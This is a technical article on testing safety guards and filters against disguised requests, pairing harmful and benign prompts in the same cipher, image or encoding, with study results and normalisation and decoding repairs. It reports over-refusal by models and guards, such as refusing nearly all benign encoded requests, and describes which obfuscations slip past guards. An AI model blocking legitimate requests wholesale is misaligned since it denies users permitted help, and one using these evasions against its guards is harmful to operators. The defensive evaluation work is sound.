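Error handling can have the same effect as a rule against odd text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes two ways a system can respond when its guard stops working. A system that fails open lets all traffic through, and one that fails closed blocks all of it. The AISIX gateway fails closed by default when it cannot read a request's bytes.

Oblakov and colleagues treat this choice as separate from a guard's ordinary errors, but a disguised request can connect the two. A filter may send encoded text to a decoder that doesn't recognise the encoding, or an LLM judge may reply to a strange request with something other than "safe" or "unsafe". In both cases, the failure setting determines the verdict, which is the same for harmful and benign requests.

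Guards can often fail to give a usable verdict even when nobody has deliberately disguised the text. Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards on 44 datasets, and in the worst case, a guard gave no usable verdict for 421 of 1,709 texts. They left such texts out of the scores, but a live system has to either allow or block them.

### Encoded attacks in a retrieval store

An operator who finds a letter-shifted attack in the logs may add it to the retrieval store, as *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* recommends for new attacks in general. But the embedding of a shifted text may reflect little except that the text is shifted.

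Suppose shifted questions have a similarity of about 0.2 to every plain entry and about 0.8 to each other, whatever their subject. With a threshold of 0.65, the filter allows them all. After the operator adds one shifted attack, the filter blocks every shifted question, including harmless ones about bread. As with a denylist, further blocklist entries can't undo this. The operator could add shifted benign examples and let the nearest entries vote. But if the embeddings represent only the format, the vote depends on how many entries of each kind are in the store. Adding benign examples then changes the overall block rate, but the filter still blocks harmful and benign shifted questions at the same rate.

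The way an operator cleans the store can prevent this but cause the opposite failure. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* started with 15,237 prompts, removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models confirmed that it was unsafe. An encoded attack that neither guard can recognise would not enter the codebook, so the filter would probably continue to allow all text in that encoding.

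This explanation is an inference from how retrieval works. No published study appears to have obfuscated harmful and benign requests in the same way and reported how often a denylist or retrieval blocklist blocked each kind. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) defines suitable measures, the rise in missed harm and the rise in over-blocking, but for language models that moderate Chinese text with altered characters. The effect on a retrieval blocklist will depend on its embedding model, since one that captures some of the meaning of encoded text will preserve some of the difference between harmful and benign requests. An operator can test this by encoding harmless questions on unrelated subjects and measuring how similar their embeddings are to each other.

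### Training on disguised attacks

A trained classifier can make the same association between format and harm. If every ROT13 example in its training data is an attack, it can label them all correctly from the format alone, without learning what the text means. A test with only attacks won't reveal this problem.

One remedy is to disguise benign training examples too. Oblakov and colleagues did this for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small 0.6-billion-parameter guard model for Russian and English. Where they could, they paired harmful examples with benign ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. They then applied eight kinds of disguise to both harmful and benign examples, producing 38,729 of the 464,092 training examples.

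One of the disguises imitates a common accident, in which someone types Russian while the keyboard is set to English. The word "рецепт" (recipe) comes out as "htwtgn". The result is effectively a substitution cipher. The table shows how the guard performed on 345 harmful Russian requests and 450 benign ones, with very slight differences in number between rows:

| Form of the requests | Harmful blocked | Benign blocked | Harm gap |
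|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.9% | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| All capitals | 93.0% | 17.3% | 0.76 |
| Russian in Latin letters | 91.9% | 13.1% | 0.79 |
| Random capitals | 86.4% | 19.3% | 0.67 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 87.5% | 26.2% | 0.61 |
| Informal rewriting | 69.3% | 10.7% | 0.59 |

In Oblakov and colleagues' tests, disguising benign requests with the wrong keyboard layout raised the share blocked from 5.3% to 26.2%, about a fivefold increase. They also report a 1.6% block rate for unchanged benign requests, but that comes from a larger set of 4,234, so comparing it with 26.2% would make the increase look sixteenfold.

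The guard still flags harmful wrong-layout requests substantially more often than harmless ones, so it has evidently learned to interpret much of this text. An earlier version missed 67.5% of the harmful wrong-layout requests, partly because several letters were converted differently in its training data than in the test. The released version missed 12.5%, although it also differed in other ways.

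The last version of the guard before release blocked 93.9% of harmful wrong-layout requests and 35.8% of benign ones, a gap of 58 percentage points. The released version blocks fewer of both, and its gap is only slightly larger. Oblakov and colleagues then tried adding training data in six more rounds and changing the training objective once, but none of these attempts reduced both kinds of error on disguised text. One round cut the benign block rate on wrong-layout text from 26.2% to 22.2%, but raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the guard missed from 9.7% to 11.6%.

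This pattern is expected if the guard extracts too little from disguised text and new data mostly changes how readily it blocks. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so either the model's size or its training data could be why it extracts too little. But a larger model doesn't always do better. On another set of examples, a model with 32 billion parameters blocked 82.7% of benign wrong-layout texts, compared with 25.3% for the small guard.

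Oblakov and colleagues wrote these Russian requests themselves and used them to choose between versions, so the figures may be optimistic.

### Two guards that mostly let ciphers through

The study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gives the most direct evidence of how trained guards behave when they may be unable to read a request. It applied 19 disguises to each of 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign prompts on the same themes, and added a sentence naming the disguise.

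WildGuard blocked none of the harmful prompts written in twelve codes and ciphers, including Base64, Morse code and several letter shifts. Llama Guard blocked 2 out of 100 in ROT13 and none in the others. Their harm gaps on these disguises therefore cannot exceed 0.02, however many benign prompts they blocked.

The guards could handle some disguises that keep the letters or words recognisable. The table shows how many prompts out of 100 the guards blocked. The benign figures for disguised text are calculated from the published gaps. "Wide letters" are the broad versions of Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting.

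| Form of the prompts | Llama Guard 3: harmful | Llama Guard 3: benign | Harm gap | WildGuard: harmful | WildGuard: benign | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 0.75 | 99 | 45 | 0.54 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 0.53 | 75 | 23 | 0.52 |
| Invisible characters | 83 | 29 | 0.54 | 71 | 23 | 0.48 |
| Accents added to letters | 79 | 42 | 0.37 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Wide letters | 85 | 53 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
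| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 0.36 | 73 | 29 | 0.44 |

With these disguises, Llama Guard blocked more benign prompts than it did in plain text, and WildGuard blocked fewer. WildGuard allowed every prompt written in wide letters.

*Unread or Unenforced?* also tested whether the guards ever blocked a prompt merely because it was encoded. It used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the guards' internal activations for plain text, to look for signs of harmful content while the guards processed disguised text. A guard that reacted only to the format would often block harmful prompts in which the probe found no such signs. In 36 of the 38 combinations of guard and disguise, this happened with at most 1 prompt in 100. The exceptions were Llama Guard on added accents (8 in 100) and on wide letters (5 in 100).

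Unreadable text does not automatically make a trained guard block everything. The evidence for this is limited, because the probe used a lenient threshold that kept the count low and had already been trained on the plain versions of the same prompts. With a stricter threshold and prompts that were new to the probe, the highest counts rose to between 7 and 26 in 100. The probe also couldn't establish whether the guards had decoded any of the ciphers, so for those the argument depends on the guards having blocked almost nothing.

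Llama Guard's results on benign prompts are another reason for caution. It blocked 23 in plain text and 53 in wide letters. It may have reacted to the format, or it may have detected a sensitive subject but not that the request was harmless. Other guards do seem to react to format. In tests by Bassani and Sanchez, the Granite Guardian models blocked nearly all safe prompts in leetspeak. Target models can do the same. In the study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the harm gap, one model refused 99% of encoded requests in both arms.

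The probe also shows that a guard can allow a harmful prompt even when its own internal information contains signs of harm. With invisible characters, the probe found such signs in about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts that Llama Guard allowed, and in about 7 of those that WildGuard allowed. Training the guard to make better decisions might fix those misses, because the guard already has the relevant information, but it would not help with a cipher that the guard cannot decode.

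### When blanket blocking makes sense

A recipe chatbot's filter can block all Base64 text with little effect on ordinary users, because few of them have a reason to send it and those who do can ask again in plain language. On a service whose users often send encoded text, the same rule would block many legitimate requests.

Let q be the share of unreadable requests that are harmful, m the cost of allowing a harmful one, and f the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking all unreadable requests is better than allowing them all if:

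q > f / (m + f)

Suppose a miss is 20 times as costly as a false block. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than 1/21, or about 4.8%, of unreadable requests are harmful. The table applies this to two imaginary services that each receive 150 encoded attacks:

| | Recipe chatbot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful unreadable requests | 150 | 150 |
| Harmless unreadable requests | 50 | 4,850 |
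| Share that are harmful | 75% | 3% |
| Cost of allowing all, in false blocks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of blocking all, in false blocks | 50 | 4,850 |

If every missed attack does harm, the recipe chatbot should block unreadable requests and the coding assistant should allow them. But Coalson and Hong measured an average success rate of only 1.3% for such disguises, at which the 150 attacks would produce about two harmful answers. If one harmful answer is as bad as 20 false blocks, the total harm is equivalent to 39 false blocks, and even the recipe chatbot would do slightly better to allow everything. Blocking would again be the better choice with a more capable target model, or in a service where one harmful answer could be disastrous.

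It is easy to underestimate how many unreadable requests are harmless, because many kinds of ordinary text are unreadable to a filter. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes Ant Group's guard for AI agents, pairs encoding attacks with benign examples, such as a greeting in Base64, a question about why web addresses contain "%20" instead of a space, practice in pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters) and an order code. Programmers paste in encoded data and error logs, and students ask how ciphers work.

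Many people also produce odd text by accident. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false positive rate more than tripled when requests were in capitals, as can happen when someone leaves caps lock on. Some characters used as disguises are also part of normal writing. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, Vietnamese accents can be stored as separate characters, and Japanese typing software can produce wide letters. A rule against such characters could have a low false positive rate overall and still block a large share of requests from one group of users.

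An operator therefore needs to estimate q separately for each kind of text and each service. A recipe chatbot has good reason to block a message written entirely in Base64, but much less reason to block Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout, because most people who send it forgot to switch layouts.

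## How to test a filter with harmful and benign requests in the same disguise

A test needs benign requests in ROT13 as well as harmful ones to show whether a filter blocks everything in ROT13. Benign requests in plain text aren't enough, because a filter that blocks all ROT13 may still let them through.

### Six groups of requests

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues start with JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same themes. They send each request to a model in three forms:

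- in plain text
- in plain text inside a wrapper, which here is a sentence announcing that the request is encoded
- in disguise, inside the same wrapper

This gives six groups of 100 requests. The main disguise replaces 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. In the second form, the wrapper labels the request as encoded even though it isn't. A tester who compares only the first and third forms can't tell whether the model reacted to the changed letters or to the label.

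The study measures how often target models refuse requests, not how often filters block them. The same design can be used for filters because a filter also makes a yes-or-no decision about each request, and a tester can count its blocks in the same six groups.

The wrapper can affect even a denylist. Suppose a tester sends the recipe chatbot requests that begin "The coded question starts here:". The word "starts" contains "tart", so the denylist blocks all 200 disguised requests. Without the wrapper-only groups, the tester might think the filter had reacted to the code.

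### Refusals by four models

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The table shows the share of requests each model refused:

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: benign | Harm gap | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: benign | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
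| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

Llama and Qwen have almost the same harm gap in plain text. When the requests are disguised, Llama refuses harmful and benign ones equally often, while Qwen keeps most of its gap. Llama would score slightly higher on a test with only harmful requests, at 99% against Qwen's 91%.

The four models tested differ by only 0.08 on disguised harmful requests, compared with 0.57 in plain text. Four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. The four models tested differ by 0.69 on disguised benign requests.

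The disguise made Mistral refuse far more often without making it measurably better at recognising harm. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap fell by 0.09, which is within the margin of error.

### How much the wrapper contributes

The wrapper-only groups split the loss into two parts:

gap lost = (plain gap − wrapper-only gap) + (wrapper-only gap − disguised gap)

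The first part is the effect of the wrapper, and the second is the effect of the changed letters. Zhang and colleagues measured both in a separate run, so the gaps differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain gap | Wrapper-only gap | Disguised gap | Lost to wrapper | Lost to letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
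| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss comes from the wrapper. Its refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 83% when the announcement appeared in front of readable text. Converting the letters back but leaving the wrapper in place would restore a gap of only about 0.16 for Llama, but nearly all of the gap for Qwen.

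### A second disguise and a training pipeline

Zhang and colleagues also looked at other disguises, but only one more was readable and gave usable results on several models. It uses Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones in this form, so its gap was 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 0.77. Mistral couldn't decode the letters and refused all 200 requests, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a failure to read, not as a measurement of its harm gap. Llama's complete failure to distinguish harmful from benign requests is therefore specific to one disguise, so a tester should report results for each disguise separately.

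They also tested whether further safety training helps. The developers of Tülu 3 released the model after each of three training stages, which made it possible to send the same requests to all three versions:

| After this stage | Plain gap | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: benign refused | Disguised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 99% | 79% | 0.20 |
| Preference training | 0.79 | 90% | 61% | 0.29 |
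| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 94% | 48% | 0.46 |

Between the first and last stages, the disguised gap grew by 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.38. Refusals of disguised harmful requests fell by five percentage points, which is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.06). A test with only harmful requests would have shown no clear change, or even a slight decline. The training widened the gap about equally in plain text and in disguise, so the difference between the two gaps stayed at about 0.35.

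### Earlier tests with disguised benign requests

Few studies test filters with harmful and benign requests in the same disguise. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform requests and two over-refusal benchmarks. Only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), reported how often disguised harmless requests were wrongly flagged as unsafe. The rate reached 40% for one model and cipher. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested jailbreaks in many forms but took their 1,000 normal prompts from one of the two benchmarks, which contains no encoded text.

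Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, did disguise benign requests when they compared filters. They left the results out of their overall score because they consider even a benign request ambiguous inside a jailbreak wrapper. The score is:

score = ¼ × disguised harmful blocked + ¼ × plain harmful blocked + ½ × plain benign allowed

The last term keeps a filter from scoring well by blocking everything, but it covers only plain text. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.926, yet a filter that matched it on plain text and blocked every disguised request would score 0.96. Operators may disagree about whether to block a harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper, but they need to know how often a filter blocks one.

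Mariaccia later worked on a successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which includes this figure. *BELLS-O* applies the same jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful requests and 100 benign ones. It also uses other datasets, including WildJailbreak, for which researchers had already generated benign prompts in jailbreak form. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports 78,710 of these benign prompts.

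Across four jailbreak datasets, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose LLMs used as filters. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest detection rate, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of benign requests, so its harm gap was only 0.13. Requests drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) were the hardest to detect. Only two of the 19 filters caught at least half of the harmful ones, and both also flagged most of the benign ones.

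Waibl and colleagues chose benign requests for variety instead of matching them to the harmful ones. They didn't test wrappers separately, and they didn't test a denylist or a retrieval blocklist.

### Which component stopped the request

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues found that a guard's share of the refusals depends heavily on the text that the tester gives it. WildGuard's share of 41–45%, mentioned earlier, came from tests in which it checked the encoded request. The table adds two other cases for the same models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, which both accept images. Each test used 100 harmful requests:

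| What WildGuard checked | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The third test can't happen in real use, because an attacker sends only the encoded request. A filter that already had the original wouldn't need to decode anything. But a tester has both versions and can easily pass the wrong one to the filter.

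The error makes a filter look much more effective than it is. WildGuard reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it checked the encoded request, and by 38 to 59 when it checked the original. Zhang and colleagues also examined other researchers' released code and data. They found that one widely used benchmark stores the original request next to the text that the attacker sends, without marking which is which, so a researcher could check the wrong one. They didn't find any published result that this had inflated.

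This mistake is especially easy to make with retrieval blocklists. Suppose a test record contains "How do I make a lemon tart?" and its ROT13 version, and the filter's store contains the same question in plain text. If the test program embeds the plain version, the similarity is 1 and the filter blocks the request. In use, the filter would receive only "Ubj qb V znxr n yrzba gneg?", whose similarity to the stored question is probably below the threshold. The test would therefore record the ROT13 request as blocked even though the filter never processed it.

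The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, because the guard may block many requests that the model would have refused anyway. The tester should therefore also run the model without a filter.

### The same request as text and as an image

Zhang and colleagues tested the image case with both harmful and benign requests. They sent each request as ordinary text, then as a picture of the same text with the typed message "Answer the question shown in the image." The table shows how many requests out of 100 each guard blocked:

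| Guard and form | Harmful | Difficult benign | Ordinary benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, so they received the same typed message every time and always allowed it. GuardReasoner-VL can read images, and its results hardly changed.

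When the harmful requests were in images, InternVL3 with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100, and InternVL3 with a text-only guard refused 91. These totals are similar even though GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 requests and the text-only guard blocked none, because InternVL3 refused the 91 itself. The difference in protection is clear with Pixtral, which refuses much less on its own. The image attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

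### Preparing and running the test

An operator should choose the threshold of a retrieval blocklist before the test, using plain-text requests that are not in the test, and keep it the same for all six groups. Choosing the best threshold separately for each disguise makes the filter look better than it is. With 100 requests in each arm, a score unrelated to harm would show an average gap of about 0.08 at its best threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same 200 requests to set several of the limits in their harm-gap study and to produce its results.

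The store shouldn't contain the test requests, unless the aim is to measure how well the filter catches exact copies. The program should also record the text that the filter receives, so the operator can confirm that it matches what an attacker would send.

The tester should also check how well the target model decodes the disguised requests in each arm. If the model decodes benign requests less reliably than harmful ones, it may refuse more of the benign ones for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and disguise, and in 15 of them the decoding rates for the two arms were within two percentage points of each other. The exception was Tülu 3, which decoded 88% of harmful requests and 78% of benign ones when they were disguised with look-alike letters.

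Counting the model's refusals usually requires an LLM judge, unlike counting the filter's blocks, and the judge's mistakes can distort the results. In the harm-gap study, the judge followed instructions to count answers that merely repeated the encoded request as refusals. This didn't noticeably affect the results for look-alike letters, but it made the results for several other disguises unusable. Some answers are also both refusals and harmful, or neither. In the guard study, 5.2% of 5,000 responses were both, because the model declined and then partly complied, and others were neither.

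Every measured rate needs a confidence interval, even a rate of zero. If a filter's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it blocks none of n benign requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 0 blocks in 100 requests is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. To show that a filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of benign requests, a tester needs about 3,000 of them with no blocks. For example, *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard against unauthorised access to web applications that blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, and adds that the true rate could be as high as 0.22%. That bound is slightly higher than 3/n, apparently because it comes from a two-sided interval.

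The harm gap is less precise than either rate alone because it combines the errors of both. With 100 requests in each arm, its margin of error can be as large as 0.14. A report should give both rates beside the gap, because a change to a filter can improve results in one arm and worsen them in the other, as Oblakov and colleagues found with HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

### Invented results for two filters

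This invented example uses the recipe chatbot, whose model is instructed not to discuss tarts. The harmful arm is 100 questions about tarts, and the benign arm is 100 questions about bread. Both arms are disguised with look-alike letters, and the wrapper includes a note about the disguise but not the string "tart". In a separate check, the model correctly writes out 96 of the disguised tart questions and 95 of the disguised bread questions in ordinary letters.

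The tester tries the denylist, the retrieval blocklist, and the same blocklist after the operator has added one disguised tart question. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The tester calculates them with the Wilson method, which works well for rates near 0% and 100%, and uses Newcombe's extension of that method for the gap.

| Filter (invented results) | Form | Tart questions blocked | Bread questions blocked | Harm gap | Tart questions answered | Bread questions answered |
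|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | – | – | – | 20 | 99 |
| None | Wrapper only | – | – | – | 25 | 98 |
| None | Disguised | – | – | – | 60 | 90 |
| Denylist | Plain | 95 (89–98) | 4 (2–10) | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.95) | 1 | 95 |
| Denylist | Wrapper only | 95 (89–98) | 4 (2–10) | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.95) | 1 | 94 |
| Denylist | Disguised | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) | 60 | 90 |
| Retrieval | Plain | 90 (83–94) | 6 (3–12) | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) | 2 | 93 |
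| Retrieval | Wrapper only | 71 (61–79) | 3 (1–8) | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.76) | 7 | 95 |
| Retrieval | Disguised | 12 (7–20) | 9 (5–16) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) | 53 | 82 |
| Retrieval with added entry | Plain | 90 (83–94) | 6 (3–12) | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) | 2 | 93 |
| Retrieval with added entry | Wrapper only | 80 (71–87) | 24 (17–33) | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.66) | 5 | 74 |
| Retrieval with added entry | Disguised | 98 (93–99) | 97 (92–99) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07) | 1 | 3 |

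The retrieval blocklist with the added entry blocks 98 disguised tart questions, compared with 12 for the original version. But it also blocks 97 disguised bread questions. The chatbot answers only 3 disguised bread questions with this filter, compared with 90 without any filter. Testing on disguised tart questions alone would therefore make the filter look much better than it is.

Forty of the disguised tart questions go unanswered with or without the denylist, so the model's refusals and misreadings account for all of them.

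The original retrieval blocklist blocks slightly more disguised tart questions than disguised bread questions, but the interval for its harm gap includes zero. With 1,000 questions in each arm, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.03. If the program had mistakenly compared the undisguised questions with the store, the disguised row would have repeated the plain row, and the filter would have appeared to keep a harm gap of 0.84.

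The wrapper-only row also shows how much each part of the disguise reduces the retrieval blocklist's gap. The wrapper accounts for 0.16 of the loss and the changed letters for 0.65. Converting the letters back before matching would therefore recover most of the gap, but the filter would still do worse than on plain text until the operator also dealt with the wrapper.

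## Repairs: normalising, decoding, and using a match as evidence

An operator can convert a request to a standard form, or decode it, before the filter looks for matches. At best this recovers the plain text, so a denylist that wrongly blocks questions about a sourdough "starter" will still block them. Other repairs treat a match as a reason to examine the request more closely rather than block it.

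### Restoring the characters

Unicode can often represent what looks like the same text with different characters. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort text collections, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence links exact alternatives, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links variants such as wide letters to their plain forms. Of Unicode's four normalisation forms, NFC and NFD handle only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD also replace compatibility variants.

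NFKC turns full-width letters into plain ones, but it leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letter attacks on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 41% of the time, with or without NFKC. A filter needs a separate table for look-alike letters and another step to remove invisible characters.

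Suppose a user writes "tart" with a wide "t", a zero-width space (shown here as a dot) and a Cyrillic "а":

| Step | Text | Does `tart` match? |
|---|---|---|
| As received | ｔ·аrt | No |
| Compatibility folding (NFKC) | t·аrt | No |
| Removal of invisible characters | tаrt, with a Cyrillic "а" | No |
| Look-alike mapping | tart | Yes |

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a longer normalisation sequence for another detector of machine-written text. The sequence maps look-alike characters first, then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The detector works better when its developers normalise only the text it checks, because normalising the training data removes disguised examples it could learn from. A denylist has no training data, but its entries must go through the same steps as the requests. Otherwise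 an entry such as "crème" will never match, because the filter strips accents from every request.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), removing invisible characters restored 97% of altered documents exactly. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing these characters as machine-written, but only 1.0% after the characters were removed.

Folding wide letters should also help WildGuard, which allowed every prompt written in them, but its false positives on plain text would return too.

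### When normalisation creates false matches

A larger look-alike table isn't always better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared a table of 47 pairs with the full list in Unicode's security standard. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the small table removed 61.8%. But the full list didn't restore detection. It also raised false positives on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors, while the small table raised them for none.

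Unicode's editors designed the full list for comparing strings, not for cleaning up text. It replaces "m" with "rn", for example, because the two look alike in many fonts. If a filter applies the list to both its denylist and requests, the mild profanity "bum" becomes "burn", and the filter blocks a question about how to stop garlic from burning. Stripping accents causes similar collisions. The French words for "peach" (*pêche*) and "sin" (*péché*) both become "peche".

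Converting digits to letters is riskier still. To catch "t4rt", an operator might convert 4 to "a", 7 to "t" and 3 to "e". Order number 74R7 then becomes "tart", and the denylist blocks a customer who asks about it. The harmless order code in *SingGuard-NSFA*, A7B3D, becomes "atbed", which contains "bed".

With a long list, such accidents add up. Suppose a denylist has 500 four-letter entries, each with eight possible spellings once digits can stand for letters. A random ten-character code has seven places where an entry could start, and each group of four characters has 36⁴ possible values. The expected number of matches per code is:

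7 × 500 × 8 / 36⁴ ≈ 0.017

With digit conversion, about 1.7% of order codes would match, compared with 0.2% without it. The operator can exempt strings in the format of its own order codes, or run a second check on requests that match only after digit conversion. The filter should also normalise a copy of each request and pass the original to the target model, so that a Persian user's text arrives with its spelling intact.

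Normalisation has no effect on text that uses ordinary characters in an unfamiliar code. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, detects look-alike letters, zero-width characters and wide letters, but misses instructions written in Base64 or in the percent-encoding used in web addresses. The study recommends putting a decoder in front of the scanner to handle these encodings.

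### Decoding before matching

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes an embedding filter that looks for Base64 in a request, decodes it and adds the label "DECODED". Its developers added this step because encoded prompts resemble benign ones in the embedding space, which supports the earlier expectation that a retrieval blocklist would let them through. Ordinary words such as "tart" also consist entirely of valid Base64 characters, so the decoder must check that its output is readable text.

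Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put several decoders in front of Llama Guard 3. The program works in this order:

1. It tries to decode the request as Base64.
2. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English.
3. For other text, it tries each shift of the alphabet until a language detector recognises English.
4. It passes the result to Llama Guard, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 940 jailbreak prompts.

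The DecipherGuard paper applied ten attacks to 1,879 unsafe prompts and kept 80% of the resulting 18,790 jailbreaks for testing. DecipherGuard blocked 94.05% of them (the paper's introduction gives 92.09%), while the baselines blocked 28.67% to 57.48%. The share blocked rose from 2.6% with the original Llama Guard to 98.7% with DecipherGuard for Base64, from 4.8% to 84.9% for shifted alphabets, and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu. The decoders were built to reverse these three disguises, so the test doesn't show how the system handles a code it has no decoder for.

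Yang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, but they do report a combined score:

score = √(share of jailbreaks blocked × share of safe prompts allowed)

DecipherGuard's score of 96.44% implies that it blocked about 1.1% of the 2,000 safe prompts. The same calculation works for the versions with one component removed:

| Version | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe prompts blocked (implied) |
|---|---|---|
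| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone blocked many more jailbreaks with almost no increase in false positives, but it raised the fine-tuned guard's block rate by less than two percentage points. Three of the ten attacks were encodings or translations, so the fine-tuned guard must have blocked at least 74% of those without a decoder, even if it blocked every other attack. It may have learned to recognise harmful requests in encoded text, or to treat all encoded text as an attack, since Yang and colleagues describe only training examples labelled "unsafe". The test can't distinguish between these explanations because all its safe prompts were in plain text.

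The decoders added 37.7 milliseconds to a 333-millisecond check, nearly all of it spent trying the alphabet shifts. The median time for Zulu was 0.5 milliseconds, probably because few requests needed translating. A call to an online translation service would normally take much longer.

A denylist can use the same decoders. A ROT13 decoder would restore the recipe chatbot's denylist to its plain-text harm gap of 0.91, provided the wrapper doesn't interfere.

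### The cost of trying every decoder

Users can encode a text more than once, so an operator may want to try decoders in sequence. With ten decoders and up to three layers, the number of candidate texts is:

10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110

If each candidate has a 0.01% chance of matching an entry by accident, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹¹¹⁰ ≈ 10.5%

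A filter with a negligible error rate per text would therefore block about one harmless request in ten. The real figure would probably be lower, because many decoders leave a text unchanged or produce similar nonsense, so their errors overlap.

Decoding can accidentally turn an ordinary word into a denylisted one. For example, ROT13 turns "green" into "terra". If the operator has denylisted a competitor called Terra, a filter that applies ROT13 to every request will block questions about green beans. DecipherGuard avoids this because it stops shifting letters as soon as it detects English.

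An operator can reduce the number of candidates by running a decoder only when the text has the right format and discarding unreadable output. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* suggests decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the text at every level. That works for Base64, but applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so the program would never finish without a depth limit.

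### When decoding loses information

A language model can decode disguises that a fixed program can't, including text in images. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the target model transcribe any image and restate the request in plain words. A guard then checked the restatement, and if it passed, the target model answered the original request. They tested this with eleven disguises, five in text and six in images.

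Transcription alone greatly increased the number of blocks on images, but the increase in blocked benign requests depended on the guard. Llama Guard 3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points on harmful requests and 9 points on benign ones. WildGuard's rose by 84 points on harmful requests and 69 on benign ones, so its harm gap (the difference between the two rates) grew by only 0.15, compared with 0.61 for Llama Guard 3.

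The table shows results for the whole system with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target model. An attack on a request counts as successful if at least one of the eleven disguises worked. The benign requests came from a benchmark of difficult cases.

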